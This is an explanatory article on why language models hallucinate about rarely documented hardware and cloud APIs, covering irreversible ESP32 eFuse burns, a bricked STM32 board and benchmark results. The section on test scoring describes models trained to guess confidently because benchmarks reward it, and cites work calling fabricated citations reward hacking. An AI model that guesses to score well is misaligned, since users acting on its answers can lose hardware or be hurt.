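# Hallucination in AI answers to technical questions where documentation is scarce and mistakes can damage hardware or hurt people

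## What a hallucinated technical answer is and how it can reach hardware

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible but false or baseless statement, command or piece of code that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind coding assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT. People also ask them about physical equipment, such as which setting clears a protection error, which pin drives a relay, or what voltage a chip requires. If someone applies a false answer to a machine, it can stop a circuit board from starting or destroy it, and if the machine moves or heats things, it can hurt someone.

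A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, mostly words and parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on a large body of existing text, and facts that appear rarely in that text are, for statistical reasons, the most likely to come out wrong. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* that a high P(y | x), the probability of answer y given question x, reflects the model's certainty given its training data and does not establish that y is true. A false name can get a high probability if it follows the pattern of many real ones.

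### Firmware, registers and thin documentation

Firmware is the software stored in a device that directly operates its hardware. Much of its work is writing to registers, small numbered storage locations in a chip whose bits control the hardware. One bit may switch on a motor driver, and a group of others may set a clock speed. Engineers can't deduce a register's number from general principles, so they look it up in the datasheet, the manufacturer's document giving a component's registers, pins and electrical limits. Bob Martin, an engineer at the chip maker Microchip, explained in Fierce Sensors' *AI hallucinations in embedded are, yes, a thing* (2026) that someone then translates the datasheet, largely by hand, into header files, which give each number a name. In his example, the name USART0_RXDATAL stands for the address 0x0800 (the prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number).

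A documentation-sparse domain is a technical subject with few public manuals, examples or discussions for a model to learn from. Firmware is often one. Martin contrasts it with Python, whose public package repository he expects to reach a million projects by the end of 2026. Large firmware projects that start closed-source tend to stay that way, and most public firmware code is in vendors' examples and large open-source projects. Even a public datasheet may be hard to use, since it can be a PDF thousands of pages long, and Martin finds that models misjudge the column widths and wrapped lines in its tables.

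Documentation can also be scarce because a manufacturer keeps its manuals proprietary, because a product is too new, or because it has too few users to generate much public discussion. In *EFUSE read/write VDD_SDIO from user application*, a thread on the forum of the chip maker Espressif, a customer explains that their firm released boards for production before any documentation mentioned that the flash memory, which holds the firmware, needed 1.8 volts. Some knowledge is held by practitioners. In the same thread, a reply passed on the hardware team's advice that 3.3 volts during start-up would damage that memory, which is how the customer learned of the risk. When versions are incompatible, public examples for one release may be wrong for the next.

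### Kinds of wrong answer

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *CodeHalu* (2024), an early classification of faulty AI-written Python, includes logic errors. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, use a narrower definition, counting only code that would work if the imagined functions or arguments existed. They exclude syntax errors, which they compare to slips of grammar. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, count only names that contradict the official documentation. Comparing hallucination rates across studies therefore tells readers little unless they know what each study counted.

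Tileria and colleagues had two models, Qwen2.5 and Codestral, update 51 pieces of Android code by replacing old API functions with new ones. An API is the set of named functions through which one program uses another program or a device. In an example involving audio playback, the generated code used a constant called CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM, which does not exist, and called setStreamType, which does exist, on an object of the wrong class. Across all 51 pieces, Qwen2.5 produced 15 invented standalone names and 28 calls to functions that the object did not have, and Codestral produced 12 and 25. The counts of 28 and 25 include both functions that belong to another class and functions that exist nowhere, so they do not show which is more common. Both models date from 2024, and the figures are a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current models make them.

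An answer about hardware can get every name right and still give the wrong register address, pin number, voltage, or gain, which is the number that sets how strongly a controller corrects a deviation. In a code library for power-management chips, Lewis He of the board maker LilyGo warns users to check the voltage setting before running the examples, because a wrong one "may burn your external load", meaning whatever the board is powering. A procedure can also be wrong even when every value in it is right. Many registers must be written in a particular order, and Martin notes that datasheets sometimes split a sequence among several options, so a model can follow the wrong branch.

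To the person who asked, a reasoning error looks much like a hallucination, but the model has the right facts and draws the wrong conclusion from them. Martin mentions settings that an engineer calculates from the chip's clock speed with a simple formula. Inventing the clock speed would be a hallucination, while miscalculating from the true one would be a reasoning error. The difference matters because giving the model a manual can supply a missing fact but does less to fix bad arithmetic. In *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025), researchers manually examined faulty AI-written descriptions of digital circuits and traced most of the errors to missing domain knowledge. They then used the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with a reference library, clearer task descriptions and repeated simulation, and reached 98.1% on VerilogEval, a standard test of circuit code.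 That score does not show how much the library contributed, but it is consistent with their diagnosis.

An outdated fact is a different kind of error because it was once true. In version 4 of Espressif's *Set Flash Voltage*, a manual page for the ESP32 microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip), the command is `espefuse.py set_flash_voltage`. Espressif now writes it `espefuse set-flash-voltage`. Finally, advice can be true and up to date but still unsafe if the user's equipment differs from what the advice assumes. Checking such advice against the manual may confirm it without revealing the danger.

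### Errors that raise no alarm

A silent error produces no error message and shows only in what the device does. Whether a mistake is silent depends largely on whether a program can check it against a list. A compiler, which translates code into the numbers that a chip executes, looks up every name and stops if a register name is missing from the header files. Martin once accidentally specified an impossible pin assignment, and the code he got back used bit names extrapolated from patterns in the header files. His code editor flagged those names before he tried to build the program.

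There is usually no such list for numbers. The compiler accepts both 0x0800 and 0x0804, and the chip writes to whichever address the code contains. A wrong value for a real register may therefore pass every check and configure something the engineer didn't mean to change. In several of Martin's other trials, the code compiled cleanly but didn't work because the device configuration was incomplete or incorrect.

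Invented names usually fail early, but there are exceptions. *Letting an LLM write embedded code*, by the training company Ac6, describes register names that fit the general style of a chip family but don't exist on the exact part in use. If a generic header file for the whole family defines the name, the code compiles without error and writes to a reserved register. Ac6's example, in which the defect appears three weeks later on one board in ten, is hypothetical, but the mechanism is sound. Similarly, an invented function in a Python program may cause no trouble until the program reaches the line that calls it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested tools that check code without running it, using Python code from six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The tools caught between 14% and 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The researchers also found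 cases by hand that no such tool could plausibly catch.

*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study on car software, classifies faults by when they are discovered. Some appear at compilation, some when the program runs, and others only as wrong behaviour in code that compiles and runs without an error. Such behaviour might mean a wrong total on a web page or, on a microcontroller, a heater that stays on.

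### From answer to damage

A case from September 2025 includes nearly all the steps. In *Has ChatGPT bricked my NUCLEO-L433RC-P board*, posted on the forum of the chip maker STMicroelectronics, freeflyer (2025) described trying to erase a development board's memory and getting an error about flash protection. The user sent ChatGPT a screenshot of the chip's option bytes, which are settings that the chip keeps when the power is off. ChatGPT attributed the error to an invalid protection range and listed new values to enter. The user accepted the diagnosis and applied the values. The erase still failed, the programming software could no longer restore the old settings, and the board would not take a new program.

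A question gets a wrong answer, the reader accepts it and follows the advice, and the advice has a physical effect. Barriers can interrupt this sequence at several points. A compiler or simulator can catch an error before anything reaches the device. An ordinary electrical fuse, or an interlock that cuts the power when someone opens a guard, can act after execution but before harm occurs. An expert can step in at any point. freeflyer was typing values into a settings window, so no compiler checked them, and expert help came last. Another forum member, AScha.3, explained that the chip had to go up one level of read protection and then back down, a sequence missing from ChatGPT's advice. freeflyer tried it and the board worked again.

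AScha.3 had said that the first step could write any value to the protection byte except 0xCC, and freeflyer entered 0xBB. STMicroelectronics' *STM32L4x6 Reference Manual*, which covers closely related chips, explains that 0xCC selects protection level 2, which the company describes as irreversible. After that, nobody can change the option bytes. STMicroelectronics' *RDP for STM32C0* gives the same rule for a different chip family. If a model had suggested 0xCC, following its answer would have permanently locked a recoverable board, even though the answer contained no invented names.

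Outcomes can be graded by how reversible they are. A restart fixes a crash. Espressif's *SD Pullup Requirements* describes a case on the ESP32 where the wrong voltage level on one pin at power-on can send the chip into an endless loop of restarts until it is reset with the right level. A device that no longer starts is a more serious problem, but someone who knows the procedure may still be able to recover it, as happened with freeflyer's device. Permanent damage is the worst outcome for the hardware. The risk of injury depends less on the chip than on what it controls and who is near it. A wrong pin number might only light the wrong lamp, but it can start a motor if one is connected to that pin.

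### One argument that cannot be taken back

The ESP32 is an example of a chip that users can permanently damage. It contains eFuses, which are bits that can be programmed only once. Burning an eFuse changes it from 0 to 1, and it can never return to 0. *espefuse*, the chip maker Espressif's manual for the tool that burns eFuses, warns that a user can permanently damage or "brick" the chip with the tool.

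Three of these bits control the voltage that the ESP32 supplies to its flash memory. By default, the level on the GPIO12 pin at reset determines this voltage, which is 3.3 volts if the pin is low or unconnected and 1.8 volts if it is high. The set-flash-voltage command takes one argument and permanently overrides the pin.

| Argument | XPD_SDIO_FORCE | XPD_SDIO_REG | XPD_SDIO_TIEH | Effect | Possible later changes |
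|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 1 | 0 | 0 | Regulator off; the flash needs external power | To 1.8V or 3.3V |
| 1.8V | 1 | 1 | 0 | Flash gets 1.8 volts | To 3.3V |
| 3.3V | 1 | 1 | 1 | Flash gets 3.3 volts | None |

The last column follows from the bits, because a change can only turn zeros into ones and the 3.3V setting has no zeros left. Returning to 1.8V would require clearing XPD_SDIO_TIEH, which the hardware does not allow.

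Suppose someone asks a model how to stop an SD card from interfering with GPIO12 at start-up. Espressif's *SD Pull-up Requirements* recommends burning the 3.3V setting. In *Unable to flash ESP32-WROOM-32*, a thread on the PlatformIO community forum, a user who had been unable to load firmware onto a board reports that this worked. The advice is right for a board with 3.3-volt flash, but on a module with a 1.8-volt flash chip, Espressif warns, "the module will stop functioning". A model that gives this advice for a 1.8-volt module has not invented anything, because the command exists and its argument is valid. The opposite mistake, burning 1.8V on a board with 3.3-volt flash, can be corrected because the third bit is still free to burn.

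There are few safeguards here. The tool warns that the operation is irreversible and waits until the user types BURN in capitals. It also has a virtual mode for trying commands without a chip, but that mode uses no real flash memory, so it can't show whether the flash would fail. The option `--do-not-confirm`, which Espressif mentions for automated scripts, removes the typed confirmation, so a script written by a model could burn the bits without pausing. For the related command that burns individual bits, the tool blocks incompatible combinations that might brick the chip, but a user can turn that check off with `--force`, according to Espressif's *Burn eFuse*. Users must do the most important check themselves by finding out which flash chip the module contains, and Espressif cautions that its own list of affected products may be out of date.

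## Why language models guess about rarely documented facts

A register's address is an arbitrary fact that follows no pattern. Birthdays are another example, and research on hallucination often uses them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

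Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, the initial stage, which fits a model to a large body of text. They prove that the resulting "base model" should make errors on rarely documented facts even if the text contains no errors. The second concerns post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant. This stage could remove many of the errors by training the model to abstain, meaning to decline to answer or say it doesn't know. They argue that errors survive because the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining. Nature published a revised version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, online on 22 April 2026. It keeps the same inequalities and adds an experiment on newer models.

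### Judging an answer and producing one

Producing only valid answers is at least as hard as telling valid answers from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by dividing all plausible texts on a subject into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The base model's error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

They then define a yes-or-no test, Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can act as the judge because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text gets the label "valid". Otherwise it gets the label "error". The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and for any base model

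err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from how the test is composed. A false text labeled "valid" appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as high. Valid texts labeled "error" lead to the same factor, but the argument takes more steps. The model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, though they may make up a much larger share of real writing. If the total probability the model gives to low-probability texts matches their share of real writing, the difference must go to errors.

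The correction |V|/|E| is small when a question has many wrong answers, such as the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. A control bit has only one wrong value, so the inequality gives little or no information in that case. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate inequality for multiple-choice questions.

The last correction, δ, concerns calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. δ is a weaker check, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the cut-off and the share of real text that they make up. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the cut-off by one factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not have reached a minimum of its loss.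 OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training.

### Facts that appear only once

If the training text never states a register's address, and addresses follow no pattern, the judge in the Is-It-Valid test can do no better than chance. The supplementary proof for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows this by treating the correct answer as if it were drawn at random after training, which is possible because nothing the model learned depends on that answer. The judge then gets half of the labels wrong on average, and doubling that rate gives an error on nearly every such question that the model answers.

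The remaining task is to find out how many such questions there are. Nobody can count the facts that are absent from a collection, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If one statement is removed from the collection at random and treated as the next to arrive, its fact is new only if no other statement in the collection mentions it. The share of statements that are the only mention of their fact therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will contain a new fact.

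Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For arbitrary facts, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_min| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E_min| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The 2 in the numerator reflects the two valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in which facts the training data includes.

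*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains an earlier form of this result. In its simplest bound, the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus miscalibration, minus 300 times the ratio of facts to possible hallucinations, minus 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents. The model in that paper generated statements without being asked a question and could not abstain. The simplest bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without this assumption, Kalai and Vempala's more general bound gives no information once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

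### If 20% of a chip family's register facts appear once

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them appear exactly once in its training data. Applying the same estimate to a chip family's registers requires more care, because the corrections to the estimate can be large.

Suppose the training data contains N statements about the family's registers, and 20% of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the data. Suppose also that every question has at least 1,000 plausible wrong answers and that δ is zero. The correction for wrong answers is then only 0.2 percentage points, but the correction for chance depends heavily on N.

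| Statements about the family (N) | Correction for chance | Guaranteed minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None |
| 300,000 | 20.2 points | None |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 points | 8.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.2 points | 15.6% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.5 points | 18.3% |

A thinly documented chip family may well have fewer than 300,000 public statements about its registers, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimate behind it still holds, because at any N, leaving abstentions aside, the expected share of singletons is within 1/N of the expected share of unseen facts. So 20% is still a reasonable guess at how often a question will concern an undocumented register, but the theorem no longer gives 99% confidence in it.

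The singleton rate is also a share of statements, not registers. In a family with 1,000 documented registers, where 200 appear once and 800 appear ten times each, a fifth of the registers are singletons. They account for only 200 of the 8,200 statements, so the singleton rate is 2.4%.

The 20% bound applies to the average over all questions, not to each address. The unavoidable errors fall on registers that the training data never covered, so a model could memorise every address that appeared once and still have a 20% error rate. The average also assumes that questions cover registers in the same proportions as the training text, where popular registers dominate. An engineer bringing up an obscure peripheral asks mostly about rare registers and should expect a much higher error rate.

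Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need make hardly more errors than this. They describe a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E_max| + 1) + 13/√N, where sr is the singleton rate and |E_max| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. A real model can do worse because it may fail to recall facts it has seen. For example, most references to books and papers appear many times online, on authors' pages and in journals, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. A model's answers about a well-documented register are therefore safer than its answers about an obscure one,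 but the theorem doesn't rule out errors in either.

### Testing the link between rarity and errors

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, very simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a film record listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. Each model trained on 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 new ones. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a hallucination rate well below the share of records that appeared only once does not contradict the bound.

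The researchers then trained four small transformer models, the design behind today's chatbots, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the training data. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect in a setting where the researchers knew every true fact. It does not show how often a commercial model would hallucinate register addresses. Tests of cloud commands come closer to answering that question.

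Miao and Kearns's other experiment relied on the −δ in the bound. If calibration forces errors, deliberately making a model overconfident about some facts should reduce them, so they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times each during the last part of training. In T5-Small, hallucinations fell by roughly 40% while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But in the two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition cut them by only 8–10%.

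Miao and Kearns warn that a model generating text freely may become inclined to produce the facts that were repeated in its training. If those facts described a popular chip, the same tendency might make that chip's values more likely to appear in answers about a rare one, though their experiments did not test this.

### Where the bound stops applying

The singleton bound covers only facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts such as arithmetic, and note that people often class those mistakes as reasoning errors. Register maps contain both patterned and arbitrary facts. Many 32-bit chips space a peripheral's registers four bytes apart, so a model can often work out which addresses exist. But the manufacturer's choices of which register goes at each address and where to leave gaps are closer to arbitrary.

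A model can also be more likely to give a wrong answer when the relation it is asked about follows a simple pattern. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models on 15 kinds of relation, such as a person's country. The questions were about invented subjects, so the only correct response was to decline. The more closely a simple linear formula matched the way a model represented a relation, the more often the model answered anyway, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Such a formula produces an output for any subject, even one that does not exist.

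The proof assumes that nothing available to the model settles the answer, so it doesn't apply when the prompt includes a datasheet with the answer. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a source it has been given, because checking against the source could filter out the mistakes. A fact's rarity in the training data then no longer makes errors unavoidable, though the model may still misread a table, as Bob Martin found with PDF datasheets.

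The theory does not cover some harmful answers. Kalai and colleagues judge a response only by the question and the answer, and they acknowledge that some errors depend on context that neither contains. For example, advice to burn an ESP32's flash voltage to 3.3 volts may be wrong for the module's flash chip, which the user may not have mentioned.

Finally, a model can escape the bound by abstaining. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Pretraining does not produce such a program because it would predict ordinary text poorly and have a large δ. Because models can abstain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

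### Why tests reward a guess

Even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, most tests give its developers a reason not to let it. Under the usual scoring, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and a blank earn zero. Some possible answer always has a non-zero chance of being right, so giving it has a higher expected score than leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On one of the nine, SWE-bench, a model has to repair real software, and a patch that fails the tests scores the same as admitting that it found no fix. The tenth, WildBench, could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

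Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt stated that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% to 20.2%. Its earlier lower score was therefore due to abstaining.

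They also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026. Each model answered a question twice and then compared its two answers, and if they disagreed, the final response was "I don't know". This cut wrong answers in all four but lowered their accuracy too. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, dropped from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy. When the questions stated how much an error would cost, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. (With no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

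This makes a strong case that common tests favour guessing, but it is weaker evidence that the tests cause a particular chatbot to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as contributors but do not separate them empirically. Developers can also choose other tests, such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which penalises incorrect guesses. On Artificial Analysis' results page for that test, Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model at 79%, but a version of Gemini 4 has the lowest hallucination rate.

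### How sure is sure enough?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

To see why, let c be the chance of being right and L the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L. That is better than zero when c > L/(1 + L), and if L = t/(1 − t), the right-hand side equals t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 instead of 3 for the 75% target, a slip that the Nature version corrects.)

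The penalty should depend on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues remark that a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity is worse than an invented meaning for an acronym. A configuration command might save an hour of reading if it is right but waste fifty hours if it is wrong, because the board is ruined and someone has to order, fit and test another. L is then 50, and acting on the answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right exceeds 50/51, about 98%. On most tests, an answer with a 95% chance of being right would get full marks if it was correct, but acting on such answers here would lose about an hour and a half each time on average.

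Checks lower the threshold. If a simulator catches nine out of ten wrong commands before they reach the board, with negligible extra effort, the average loss from a wrong answer drops from fifty hours to five and the threshold falls to 5/6, or 83%. A typical programming question has a low threshold because a compiler or a test run exposes many errors with little effort. Where a mistake could injure someone, no number of saved hours justifies the risk, and the person should check the manual however confident the model is.

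All this requires the model's stated confidence to reflect how often it is right. If a model reports 99% confidence on answers that are right 90% of the time, its user would act on every one and lose about four hours per question. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of miscalibration, and the one that matters to this user is semantic miscalibration, where confidence does not reflect correctness. The δ in the theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, which is how well a base model's output matches the distribution of real text. This kind forces errors in a base model, and a model can have it and still give the engineer no usable warning.

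In results from early 2026, Kalai and colleagues told the four models that each error would lose them the equivalent of 3 or 9 points. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. Newer models have since replaced these four, but users rarely state a penalty, and a question about a register looks much the same whether the register controls a status light or a heater.

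### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Post-training teaches models to abstain in some cases, and researchers at Anthropic have traced part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features makes the model more likely to say it cannot answer, and appears to be active by default whenever someone asks the assistant a question. Features for well-known people and topics suppress this group.

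The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gave an apology and no sport when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name. When the researchers strengthened the model's "known answer" features during the Batkin question, it named a sport, such as chess.

The same suppression can happen without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some "known answer" features were weakly active in the Karpathy case, and the model declined once the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the Karpathy error as a misfire in which the familiar name switches off the default of declining, and the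 model then produces a plausible answer.

These are selected cases from one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to make their interventions strong compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

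Other models also often fail to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance in every model, but the tendency to answer was still stronger on 27% of the unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). Components that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. Many of the questions were unanswerable because the researchers had removed a document or because no definite answer exists, so these percentages can't be applied to questions about obscure chips.

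The familiar-name mechanism might help explain why models answer confidently about little-known variants of well-known chips. This is an inference, since Lindsey and colleagues tested people's names, not part numbers. Names like STM32 and ESP32 appear often in public text, and a question about a new or rare variant contains the same string. If that string activates "known answer" features as Karpathy's name did, a model asked for a register address would give one instead of declining, and the most plausible address would often be the one the popular chip uses. That address would be correct for many registers, because manufacturers reuse designs within a family, but wrong where the variant differs.

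At most, the mechanism explains why a model doesn't say "I don't know"; the model lacks the fact because documentation is scarce. Training that rewarded guessing could also produce the same confident answer on its own. Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking a model for the same register on a popular chip, on a rare variant with a similar name, and on an equally rare chip from an unfamiliar maker. If the name matters, the model should abstain less often on the rare variant than on the unfamiliar chip, even though the training data covers both equally poorly.

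## Commands for rarely used cloud services

A function's name is easier to count in public code than a register's address, and cloud platforms offer thousands of functions, some very common and some almost unused. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) uses such counts to measure how often models fail when examples are scarce. Its test, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure, which rent out computing power and storage. Newer models have replaced all twelve in the study, so the scores describe mid-2024, but it is still the most direct measurement of this effect.

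### Counting examples and checking calls

Each task is an unfinished program that loads the library for one cloud service, opens a connection and gives a comment such as "Add a user to an IAM group" (IAM is the AWS system that controls access). The model has to write the next call. The researchers counted how often each function's name occurs in relevant files of The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models. Rare functions occur 0 to 10 times, medium ones 11 to 100 times, and common ones more than 100 times. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data, so the counts only approximate how often each function appears in it. Another function with the same name can also inflate a count.

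Rare functions might be harder to call for reasons other than rarity, such as needing more arguments. To limit this effect, the researchers chose groups of functions with a similar spread in the number of required arguments.

They checked each call against a stub, an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. Python tries to match, or bind, the model's call to the stub. The call is valid if the name is right, every required argument is there and the function accepts every argument given. Nothing has to run on a real account. But binding ignores the arguments' values, so a call that deletes the wrong message would count as valid, much as a compiler accepts a wrong register address.

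Every model wrote fewer valid calls as the functions became rarer. The table gives the share of valid calls for three of them.

| Model | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

On common functions these models are within ten points of each other, but on rare ones GPT-4o's share of valid calls is more than three times StarCoder2-3B's. A larger model may retain more from a few examples. GPT-4o still failed on most rare functions, although it solved 90.2% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The trend fits the theory that models err most on rarely documented facts, though a band of 0 to 10 occurrences is not the same as the singleton rate in that theory.

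The percentages imply that GPT-4o failed 164 of the 267 tasks on rare functions. In 87 of those it called a function that does not exist, in 55 it used the right function with the wrong arguments, and in 22 it called a different real function. For the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, invented `get_latest_upgrade_details`, a name that closely follows the comment's wording. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. In another task it called `get_application_health` where the comment required `get_deployed_application_health`. Both of those functions exist. Calling the invented function stops the program with an error, while calling the wrong real one could return a genuine health report about the wrong thing.

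### Looking up the documentation

Retrieval means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it answers. In Jain and colleagues' version, the model first writes a call from memory. A program then searches an index of all the AWS and Azure functions for the function name in that call, using a standard keyword-matching formula called BM25. It adds the documentation of the best match to the top of the task, and the model writes the call again. An invented name can still lead to the real one if they share words such as "upgrade".

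To find out which parts of the documentation help, the researchers varied how much of the correct document they gave StarCoder2-3B. Without any documentation, 41.80% of its calls were valid across all 622 tasks. The function's name alone raised this to 52.73%, and the name with a list of required and optional arguments raised it to 86.82%. The full documentation was only slightly better, at 88.75%, and was thirteen times as long as the list. Most of the small model's errors therefore came from missing information, though about one call in eight was still invalid with the exact specification in the prompt.

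A real search often returns the wrong document. The researchers simulated this with a retriever that returned the right document half of the time. StarCoder2-3B's score on rare functions still rose from 11.61% to 46.07%, but its score on common functions fell from 84.39% to 67.32%. The model matched its score without retrieval on common functions only when the retriever was right more than 80% of the time.

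GPT-4o's scores fell more, from 93.66% to 54.63% on common functions and from 66.40% to 51.45% on average over all tasks. A model that always followed the document, right or wrong, would score about 50%, so GPT-4o seems to have followed the documents over its own knowledge, which was usually correct.

### Deciding when to look

Jain and colleagues tried two ways to avoid unnecessary lookups. One was to retrieve documentation only when the function name in the model's first attempt wasn't in the index. With the same half-right retriever, this brought StarCoder2-3B back to 85.37% on common functions. On rare functions it scored 35.96%, about ten points less than with constant retrieval, because the model sometimes named a real function that was wrong for the task or misused the right one, and the index check catches neither mistake.

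The other remedy is to retrieve documentation when the model gives any token in the function name a probability below a threshold. This works only if the model's confidence tracks correctness, as it did for the models the researchers examined.

They then combined the two methods, looking up documentation if the function's name was missing from the index or the model's confidence was below 0.8. GPT-4o looked up 3.41% of common functions and 50.56% of rare ones. Its share of valid calls rose to 94.15% on common functions and 55.43% on rare ones, and its average rose by 8.2 points to 74.60%. CodeGemma-7B's average rose by 16.4 points. DeepSeekCoder-33B's average rose by 8 points, but its score on common functions fell by 3.4 points.

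For firmware, a chip's header files could serve as the index, but both remedies check only the name. Neither would trigger a lookup if a model confidently wrote a real register's name with a wrong value.

### Rare functions and new ones

CloudAPIBench can't separate functions that have few public examples because they are new from older functions that have few because hardly anyone uses them. One of the paper's examples of a rare function was a recent release. The difference matters to someone with an unusual device, because examples of a new chip may accumulate before the next model is trained, while an obscure ten-year-old chip may never get many more.

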